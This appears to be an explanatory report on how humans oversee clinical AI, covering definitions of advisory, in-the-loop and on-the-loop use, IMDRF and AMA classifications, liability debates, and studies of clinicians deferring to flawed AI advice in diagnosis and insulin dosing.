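# Human Oversight of Clinical AI: Advisory Use, Review of Each Case, and On-the-Loop Monitoring

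## What do advisory, in-the-loop and on-the-loop mean in clinical care?

Clinical AI is software that analyzes health data, such as scans, laboratory results or medical records, to help people care for patients. Human oversight of clinical AI means that people check the software's output and can correct it or stop the software. Clinical AI ranges from programs that show doctors suggestions they are free to ignore, to devices that change a patient's treatment while nobody watches. Most of it is near the advisory end of this range and provides clinical decision support, which is information or recommendations for someone making a decision about a patient's care.

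Writers usually describe oversight by where the human stands relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in data, reaches a result and acts on it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a US professional society, calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, apply the term to almost any collaboration in which clinicians validate, refine or override an algorithm's recommendations, while *Clinical AI in Radiology* uses it for review before an output influences care. In personnel management, *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* even counts intervention during a system's development as part of being "on the loop".

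Most of the confusion about these terms clears up when we ask whether a person must act before an output affects a patient, and whether a person can still stop or reverse the effect afterward.

### One insulin dose under four arrangements

Many people with type 2 diabetes eventually need insulin, a hormone that lowers blood sugar. Finding the right dose takes repeated adjustment. Too little leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes an algorithm that analyzes two weeks of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor the patient wears, and recommends a dose adjustment once a week. Suppose such a program calculates that a patient who injects 20 units every night should inject 22.

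An advisory-only program may inform or recommend but cannot order, change or withhold care. For example, it might display a recommended dose of 22 units of insulin beside the glucose chart of a patient who now injects 20. The doctor may agree, choose 21, or never open the screen, in which case the patient keeps injecting 20.

Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review and approve each output before it takes effect. The program might write an order for a new dose and place it in the doctor's queue, where the doctor can click to send it to the pharmacy or delete it. The dose stays the same unless the doctor approves the order. Approval is weak evidence of a careful review, because people tend to follow automated suggestions even when they are wrong, which is known as automation bias.

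With a human on the loop, the program changes the dose without needing anyone's approval, for example by sending a new setting to an insulin pump. A nurse watches a dashboard of all the patients on the program and can halt it for any of them. Safety therefore depends on the nurse's ability to intervene, which is limited because nobody can remove insulin that is already in the body. If the dose is too high, the nurse can only stop the pump from delivering more and treat the low blood sugar.

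Human-out-of-the-loop means that the same program and pump operate with nobody assigned to supervise them. The patient may still well notice a problem, and somebody can presumably switch the pump off.

Advisory-only and human-in-the-loop systems both require a person to act before the patient's care changes, which is probably why people use the terms interchangeably. But "advisory-only" describes what the system may do, and "in-the-loop" describes what the person must do. If nobody reads a program's suggestions, it is still advisory-only, but no human is in the loop. When a program queues orders for a doctor to approve, a human is in the loop, but the program is not strictly advisory because its own order goes out once the doctor clicks.

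It also matters who the human in the loop is. According to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, Hygieia's d-Nav recommends insulin doses to patients with minimal involvement from their clinicians, so the person who acts before each dose is the patient. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) restricts the "human" in the loop to health system staff, which would rule out d-Nav's users. It is clearer to ask in each case whether anyone must approve the output and whether that person is a clinician.

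Definitions of "on the loop" also differ over timing. For Poursoltan and colleagues, the software acts first and staff review its actions later, sometimes only a flagged or sampled portion of them. AMIA's diagram of the terms shows the human supervising and intervening if needed. A Friday audit of Monday's insulin doses would meet the first definition but would not help a patient who was harmed on Tuesday. Poursoltan and colleagues recognize this problem and have evaluators ask whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. If review always comes too late for that, the system is in practice out-of-the-loop for the patient being treated, although the audit may still help later patients.

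One product can combine these arrangements. The insulin program might make small changes on its own and send large ones to a doctor. A hospital can also run the program silently first, showing nothing to the people giving care while it logs each proposed dose and compares it with what happened. Poursoltan and colleagues treat this "silent deployment" as a way to check local performance before the software influences anyone.

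### One patient or a whole hospital

A different program might calculate each week what share of a hospital's insulin-treated patients had low blood sugar, and notify the diabetes team when the figure rises on a ward. This is aggregate monitoring: tracking groups of patients, a service or another AI system, without issuing a decision about any one patient. It isn't decision support under AMIA's definition, which requires "person-specific information".

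The dosing program and the hospital tracker differ in how their errors reach patients. If the dosing program wrongly proposes 32 units of insulin and a pump delivers them, one identifiable person is in danger that night. If the tracker wrongly reports a rise, the team spends a morning looking through charts, and several people would have to make further decisions before anyone's insulin changed. If the tracker misses a real rise, however, a whole ward can be exposed to a bad protocol for weeks, possibly without any single case looking unusual enough to prompt concern.

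Using hospital-wide data does not make a program aggregate. If the tracker lists the patients most likely to go low tonight, it produces outputs about individuals. If it automatically lowers the standard starting dose on a ward, it treats many patients at once. If it does neither, it makes no decision about any one patient, so on-the-loop monitoring by a person is a plausible form of oversight, subject to conditions on what happens when the tracker fails.

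### Where the words came from

The vocabulary is older than clinical AI, and part of it comes from engineers who worked on controlling machines at a distance. In the 1970s, murky water and slow, noisy communication links made it hard to guide an undersea robot's mechanical arm by hand. One solution was supervisory control, in which a computer on the vehicle carries out a task alone for a short period under restricted conditions, while a distant person monitors it and occasionally steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control such machines at different degrees of automation.

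Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed this into levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several levels on a simulated control task and examined intermediate levels as a possible remedy for "out-of-the-loop performance problems". There, "out of the loop" describes a person who is nominally in charge but has lost touch with what the system is doing, whereas the newer usage applies it to a system that has no supervisor.

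Military planners and their critics did much to shape what these terms mean today. The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, as quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. The same qualification applies in medicine, where a nurse responsible for 400 insulin pumps on one screen might have too little oversight of them to count as on the loop.

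### How device regulators sort software

Regulators start from what a product is for. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), defines a medical device as an instrument, machine, piece of software or similar article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, and that does not work mainly as a drug does. IMDRF is a voluntary group of regulators, and its documents are not themselves law. Intended use is the manufacturer's objective intent, as reflected in its specifications, instructions and other information. Software that does the same insulin calculation could therefore be a medical device or a classroom exercise, depending on what its maker intends. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two otherwise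 identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts, such as a specialist's clinic and a patient's home.

The 2014 document gives software three possible roles. Software informs care when its information will not trigger an immediate or near-term action, as when it lists treatment options. It drives care when it guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping a clinician reach a diagnosis or by picking out early signs of disease. It diagnoses or treats when someone will use its information to take an immediate or near-term action, or when it delivers therapy through a connected device. Combining the role with the seriousness of the patient's condition gives a category from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest:

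| Patient's condition | Diagnose or treat | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

IMDRF places a mealtime insulin dose calculator in Category II, as software that drives care in a serious condition. Some of these calculators would seem to belong in a higher category, because a note in the same document treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support.

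These roles describe how much weight the information carries, regardless of who approves it. Software that tells a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding, so that doctors can choose a treatment quickly, belongs in Category IV even if a doctor makes the final choice. The 2025 document describes human involvement separately, using four degrees of autonomy. A person considers a non-autonomous output while making a decision. A supervised output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene or stop the device. An autonomous output takes effect without any user intervention. A conditionally autonomous output does so only in selected cases. IMDRF gives the example of software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.

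### What "autonomous" means on a US medical bill

Medical billing in the United States uses other terms. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes for reporting medical services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without calculating a new measure or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but no independent interpretation. Autonomous software generates clinically meaningful interpretations without a clinician's involvement at the time.

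The autonomous category is broader than its name suggests, because all three of its levels leave a clinician some part to play. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must accept or reject it. At Level II, an action will go ahead, but the clinician gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel it beforehand, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts managing the patient and continues unless a clinician intervenes. Billing code 0740T, whose official wording Coding Ahead reproduces, covers setting up an "autonomous algorithm-based recommendation system" for insulin doses. The software interprets the data by itself, but its output is still a recommendation.

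The vocabularies line up only roughly:

| Arrangement | Must a person act first? | Can a person stop or reverse it afterward? | Nearest IMDRF degree of autonomy | Nearest AMA category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only | Yes | Depends on the treatment | Non-autonomous | Assistive, augmentative or autonomous Level I |
| Human-in-the-loop | Yes, for every output | Depends on the treatment | Non-autonomous | Assistive, augmentative or autonomous Level I |
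| Human-on-the-loop | No | Yes, within limits, and someone has that job | Supervised | Autonomous Level II or III |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | No | Perhaps, but nobody has that job | Autonomous | None |

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

How many errors people must catch under any of these arrangements depends on how often the software is wrong, and whether it misses cases or raises false alarms. A false alarm is a warning about a patient who would have been fine. For a program that warns staff which patients will have low blood sugar overnight, sensitivity is the share of patients who do go low that it flags. Specificity is the share of patients who stay safe that it doesn't flag.

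Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will go low, and the program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of its 140 warnings are false alarms. If only 10 patients were going to go low, the same program would raise 108 warnings, 99 of them false. The rarer the problem, the more of a reviewer's time goes to false alarms. IMDRF lists the resulting "notification fatigue", in which users grow desensitized to alerts, among the risks for makers to consider. Lowering the program's threshold for a warning would catch more of the missed patients but raise more false alarms. Requiring a clinician to review every warning would not help the five patients the program missed, because it gave no warning about them.

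## Why are clinical AI systems usually limited to giving advice?

Software that can work out an insulin dose could usually send the order too. One reason to make it wait for a clinician's approval is that it makes mistakes. Other reasons, such as responsibility and respect for patients, would still apply if the software were more accurate than the clinician. Some of the arguments support reviewing every case, while others mainly support better testing or letting patients ask for a human.

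### Clinicians know things that aren't in the record

Software works from recorded data, which leaves out some of what matters to a decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a hypothetical program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can correct for that. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from diabetes care, in which software recommends starting insulin and the clinician decides against it after hearing what the patient wants.

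This argument works only if the clinician also acts on the extra information. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. She has reported a recent bout of diarrhea and vomiting, which can make warfarin act more strongly. Based on her blood tests, software wrongly recommends a higher dose. Her doctor agrees, and a week later she is hospitalized with a bleed that requires surgery. Clinicians can also make too many exceptions. Crootof and colleagues point out that every patient is different in some way, and that a clinician who makes an exception for each difference loses the benefits of treating like cases alike.

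Lawton and colleagues would instead have the software predict the results of each treatment option, such as the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the clinician and patient. The clinician would then combine information, as in ordinary clinical work, rather than accept or reject a recommendation. Software could also collect some of the missing context by asking the patient questions, so the argument about missing context is strongest where nobody could have known in advance what to ask.

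### Two checks can catch more errors than one

A program and a clinician can catch some of each other's mistakes if they tend to make different ones. Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a program that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its decisions were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. The gap is large, though this wasn't an experiment and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Many errors also got past the reviewers.

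A second check adds less when both checkers tend to miss the same cases. Suppose a program misses 10 of every 100 lung cancers on chest X-rays, and a radiologist working alone also misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 cancer in 100 gets past both. But if the radiologist looks less carefully at X-rays that the program has cleared, 6 of the 10 cancers it missed might get past both. In Medical Protection's second hypothetical case, a radiologist is reassured by a program that found nothing and reports no significant abnormality on a man's X-ray. Six months later, the man's cancer has spread to his bones.

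A second check can also add errors. Suppose the program and the radiologist each wrongly flag 10% of healthy people, again independently. If a flag from either leads to more tests, 19% of healthy people will have tests they don't need. If the radiologist makes the final decision instead, they can wrongly overrule the program.

One remedy is for the clinician to reach a view before seeing the program's output. This keeps the checks more independent but gives up most of the time the software might have saved. Studies of how often clinicians catch AI errors in practice often have disappointing results.

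### Some harms are permanent

If a mistake causes permanent harm, a review afterward comes too late for that patient. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a hypothetical case that researchers presented to mock jurors. A patient with a suspected stroke has a brain scan to rule out bleeding. The radiologist misses a bleed, and the patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse and causes irreversible injury. Someone needed to check the scan before the patient received the drug. But the AI had flagged the bleed, so giving the radiologist the last word did not protect the patient.

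Waiting can cause permanent harm too. A stroke caused by a clot destroys more of the brain the longer it goes untreated. Suppose a program makes a disabling error in 10 of every 1,000 patients, and a reviewer catches 6 of these. If the delay for review disables 2 other patients, the review prevents 4 disabilities overall. If the delay disables 8, the review causes 2 more than it prevents. The risk of irreversible harm therefore justifies checking beforehand only when the check is fast enough, and catches enough errors, to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

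### One flaw can affect thousands of patients

A flawed program can make the same mistake wherever it runs, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's own patients. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts legal scholar Nicholson Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where it was built, but failed at other hospitals. It had picked up on features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. Such a flaw might do less damage if a different clinician reviewed each output.

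It might also leave the flaw undiscovered, because each clinician sees few of the errors. Suppose 100,000 patients use a program that gives dangerous advice to 1 in 500 of them, or 200 people. A doctor who treats 250 of the 100,000 will more likely than not see no affected patient. If the doctors catch half of the errors, they protect 100 people, but no doctor sees enough errors to notice what they have in common.

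Someone who pools the results from every hospital could notice a shared flaw. The danger of such a flaw is therefore a better reason to test software at each new site and monitor it afterward than to require approval of every output. Case review still helps individual patients in the meantime, and clinicians can help reveal the flaw by recording why they override the software. Testing at each site takes expertise and staff, though, and The Regulatory Review notes that many small or underfunded hospitals lack both and rely on their clinicians instead.

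### Someone has to answer for the decision

Unlike software, a licensed clinician can explain a decision, pay damages for it and lose a license over it. According to Lawton and colleagues, under National Health Service (NHS) guidance in England, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Crootof and colleagues accept that holding the professional accountable can be fair if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the decision.

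If the person lacks these, the arrangement can assign blame without giving anyone control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. One of the paper's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, and the readings the operators used instead were misleading, so they shut off pumps that were supplying water. Headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room they relied on.

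Lawton and colleagues introduced a related term for medicine, "liability sink." A clinician becomes a liability sink by absorbing legal liability for an AI recommendation while having little influence over how the system produced it. Elish's term covers any kind of blame, including blame in the press, while theirs is mainly about legal liability.

They also explain why an injured patient in England and Wales would probably sue over the doctor's conduct. To win a product liability claim against the developer, the patient must identify and prove a defect, which is expensive when nobody can easily explain how the software works. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also appears not to cover software that comes without hardware. A negligence claim needs less evidence, and if it succeeds, the doctor's employer usually pays, so the patient has someone solvent to sue. But a court must still find that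 the doctor was at fault, and clinicians involved in patient safety incidents sometimes suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. The developer also has less financial reason to fix the product.

Some lawmakers have started to change this. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. According to Medical Protection, it also stops developers from excluding their liability by contract, and lets courts presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. Medical Protection wants similar legislation in the UK. It defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in moving liability to developers, but its analysis of the 1987 law matches that of Lawton and colleagues. Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence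 claims* reports that the UK government responded by promising to review the recommendations, and that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, is drafting guidance on AI liability. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability in the United States from the human in the loop to the people who create AI products.

The need for accountability doesn't by itself require a clinician to approve every case. The law could instead hold a developer, a hospital or a doctor who runs the whole service responsible for what the software does.

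### Following or overriding the software

Malpractice law also affects how clinicians use advice. US courts generally ask whether a doctor met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. Courts have not settled how AI changes that standard. If software recommends an unusual drug for migraines, a doctor who prescribes the usual drug instead is generally safe from liability, even if the software was right. A doctor who follows the software and harms the patient is more likely to be held liable, because the treatment departed from normal practice. This encourages doctors to accept advice that confirms what they would have done anyway and to ignore advice that might have improved on normal practice.

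Jurors may push doctors in the other direction when AI finds something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. AZmed, which has an interest in selling such software, gives the figures for the 1,334 participants in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. When AI had caught the brain bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when AI had missed it too. Telling participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms reduced the 72.9% to 48.8%.

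In the later mock trial about the stroke patient, nearly 300 jurors each considered one of two versions of the case, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist had read the scan either once, after the AI flagged it, or twice. Nearly three quarters of jurors found against the radiologist who read it once, and just over half against the one who read it twice, although both made the same mistake. These were laypeople judging hypothetical cases, and many real claims settle before a jury hears them. But a radiologist who learns of these results has a reason to go along with AI flags, including false ones, which would make the second check less independent.

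When deciding whether a doctor was negligent, English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor should not be negligent merely for rejecting advice from software that is more accurate on average. Such software may not be more accurate than the particular doctor using it, and a good average can hide worse results for patients who are underrepresented in the training data. Berz proposes that a doctor could be liable for rejecting the advice only if the software was lawful and suitable for the patient, a recognized body had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. If those conditions were met, a doctor who departed from the advice would need to give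 a reason.

Medical Protection fears that doctors could face claims whether they follow the software's advice or override it. Berz's conditions would reduce this risk for doctors who override the software, but wouldn't fully protect those who follow bad advice.

### Patients may have a right to a human decision

Some people object to automating serious decisions, however accurate the system is. They argue that letting a system decide a person's care from data alone treats that person as an object. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this argument, that a human decision is inherently more respectful, from a weaker form, that the human matters because they can listen to the patient, explain the decision and change it.

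The strong form does not deal well with reviewers who approve everything, since a doctor who spends two seconds on a case shows the patient little respect. The weaker form avoids this problem, but it requires more than a signature. A Bar-Ilan University article similarly argues that a rule requiring a human in the loop is not enough, because patients are often frightened, confused or impaired and depend on professional judgment.

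The UK public is also split over the use of AI in NHS clinical decisions, with around two in five on each side, according to a King's College London paper from May 2026 cited in Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*. Giving patients a right to request human review would suit a divided public better than making everyone wait for one. European law already gives people a right to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions, although Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human's review.

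### Mandatory review can mean no care

Most of these arguments assume that a suitable clinician is available. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, suggests that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarcest, and gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease without an ophthalmologist. In a Michigan Law interview, Price points out that such a tool loses its value in places without ophthalmologists if one must double-check its answers. Without unreviewed software, patients there may get no eye exam.

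*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that even where clinicians are available to oversee AI, research increasingly shows that they are poorly prepared to do so. Price wants developers to test their software with minimal oversight from clinicians, and experts to check random samples of its work once it is in use. Where clinicians stay in the loop, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give them a clear, limited role and the training to perform it.

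A shortage of doctors does not make software safe, so the case for dropping review depends on tests in the places where people will use the software without a doctor. The racial makeup of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2012 and 2020, according to The Regulatory Review. Patients with the least access to doctors may also be the ones for whom developers have the least evidence, and they may have nobody to consult if the software's advice seems wrong.

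### What is the human supposed to do?

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without deciding what the human is for. They call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something that algorithms do badly and add a person to do it, without considering how automation changes the person's job. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human might fill, often several at once:

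| Role | What the human is for | Example in clinical care |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation | A doctor notices that a dose is wrong for this patient |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | A nurse switches off a faulty pump |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | A doctor explains why a patient was refused surgery |
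| Dignitary | Showing respect for the person affected | A doctor discusses end-of-life care in person |
| Accountability | Bearing responsibility | A doctor signs the order |
| Stand-in | Showing that someone has done something about the risk | A committee adds a sign-off to reassure the public |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | A drug order waits until a pharmacist approves it |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human's job | A hospital retains a reviewer whose checks add nothing |
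| Interface | Helping people use the system | A nurse enters symptoms and explains the result |

What a human reviewer needs depends on their role. A reviewer who is meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who has to justify a decision must understand it but doesn't need the power to change it, and one who is there to take the blame only has to be present. Any of these arrangements could satisfy a law that only requires "human review", but only some of them protect patients.

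People can also have unstated reasons for limiting AI to advice. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily present that wish as a concern about errors. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* similarly accuses manufacturers of using clinician review to pass risk from their products to the people who use them. Hardian Health advises makers of AI devices, some of which work without review of each case, so it also has an interest in the debate.

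### A routine renewal and a first dose

Consider a woman who has taken the same dose of the same blood pressure tablet for four years. Her doctor has retired, her tablets run out on Friday, and the next available appointment is in seven weeks. An AI system could renew her prescription, as Utah has allowed in pilot programs.

The case for requiring a doctor to approve this renewal is weak. A doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, so much of the relevant human judgment has taken place. She might have developed a new problem since then, but the program can ask about common ones and refuse to renew if an answer is worrying. A second check would still catch some errors, but she could miss up to seven weeks of treatment while waiting for it. If the program renews only a month's supply at a time, a doctor can reverse most mistakes later. Someone must answer for the service,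 but that could be the company or clinic that runs it. If she wants a human to decide, she can wait for the appointment. The program might overlook the same drug interaction in thousands of people, which is a serious risk, but audits protect against that better than a doctor's approval of each renewal.

Nearly every argument for review holds when a patient arrives at a hospital with a suspected stroke and may need a first dose of t-PA, although the review must be quick. A mistake could cause a fatal bleed, and nobody can take the drug back. The staff can ask the family for details that may not be in the record, such as when the symptoms began and whether the patient recently had surgery. Doctors are already in the building, so a check may take only minutes. They can examine the patient and refuse to give the drug, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible if they have enough time and information.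 The patient may be unable to speak, and the family will probably want a person to explain the choice.

The hypothetical case of the radiologist who overrode a correct AI warning shows that the form of the review also matters. A safer rule would let either the doctor or the software delay the drug, and require a second doctor to step in immediately when they disagree.

If the woman took warfarin, whose effect can change with a stomach illness, even a repeat prescription might need a recent blood test and someone able to interpret it. So the difference between these cases isn't simply that one is a renewal.

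## Does a clinician's review catch the AI's mistakes?

A clinician's review catches some of an AI's mistakes but misses many. Researchers often measure this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how many follow it. In other experiments, clinicians receive ordinary advice that is mostly right, which usually makes them more accurate than they would be alone. The same clinicians using the same software can be more accurate overall and still follow its advice when it is wrong.

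### Planting errors in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one of the clearest tests, a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

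The physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the harm was limited to the other three cases, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger.

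The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't test whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes, suggests that it is. Correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

Earlier experiments found the same problem in reading scans. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

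| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated, and few hospitals would knowingly use one that was wrong 30% of the time. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious, so radiologists might defer even more to a product that is rarely wrong.

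*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether an AI's explanations help clinicians spot its mistakes, as developers often hope. The study asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which might diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had supposedly relied on, which could have revealed that those parts were the wrong ones, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, also concludes that the visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

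Clinicians' review seems to work better when they receive full and accurate information about the model's recommendations. Price describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato in which physicians who received a lot of accurate information did better than the model alone. Those who received only a little information, or a lot that was only somewhat accurate, did worse than the model.

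### A wrong answer with a convincing citation

Many medical chatbots now cite sources, which gives clinicians a way to check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use these citations. They built a system called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers a question. They then tested it with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

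The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of them did worse. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if at least one source seemed to support that answer, and 34.0% of the time if none did.

When CORA was wrong, citations had the opposite effect on safety. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so some questions may have been ambiguous enough both to produce a plausible citation and to make a physician doubt the right answer. Still, the physicians had just examined the sources, which is probably more checking than a busy doctor does.

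The study's counts also show where the remaining errors came from:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Number of decisions | Physician wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of these (about a third). In 17 others, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the remaining 44, they were wrong before they saw CORA's answer and still wrong afterward.

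The physicians also failed to adopt the right answer in 61 cases where CORA could have corrected them. As a result, they did worse with CORA's help than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of the decisions. A hospital that only warned its staff against trusting AI too much might lead them to reject good advice more often.

### How often will both miss the same case?

A simple formula shows how much deference weakens a second check. Suppose the AI misses a share *m* of patients who have a disease. In a share *d* of those misses, the clinician defers to the AI and so misses the disease too. In the rest, the clinician makes an independent judgment, but still misses a share *h*. The share of patients with the disease whom both miss is then:

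*m* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

The first term in the brackets covers the cases where the clinician defers, and the second covers those where the clinician looks properly but misses the disease anyway. If the AI misses 10% of cases and an independent clinician misses 15%, the results are:

| How often the clinician defers to an AI miss (*d*) | Share of disease that both miss | Patients missed per 1,000 with the disease |
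|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 20% | 3.2% | 32 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 58 |
| 80% | 8.3% | 83 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 |

A clinician who never defers to the AI catches 85 of its 100 misses. If the same clinician defers to it 80% of the time, they catch only 17.

Better software doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose an upgrade halves the AI's miss rate to 5%, but clinicians trust it more and defer to it in 80% of its misses instead of 20%. The share that both the AI and the clinician miss rises from 3.2% to about 4.2%. The newest models make fewer mistakes than the ones in most of these experiments, but how much this helps patients depends partly on how clinicians respond.

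The formula is easy to misuse because *h* is the clinician's miss rate in the cases that the AI misses, not their usual miss rate. Those cases may be harder than average. For example, the physicians who used CORA were wrong on their own in 29% of all decisions, but in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong.

The physician and CORA were both wrong in 8.3% of decisions. If their errors had been unrelated and the physicians had never deferred to CORA, the figure would have been about 3.7%. About half of the difference arose because physicians and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong, and the other half because physicians abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one. Reducing deference would have fixed only the second half. To reduce the first half, a hospital would need a reviewer with different strengths, such as a specialist, or another source of information, such as a further test.

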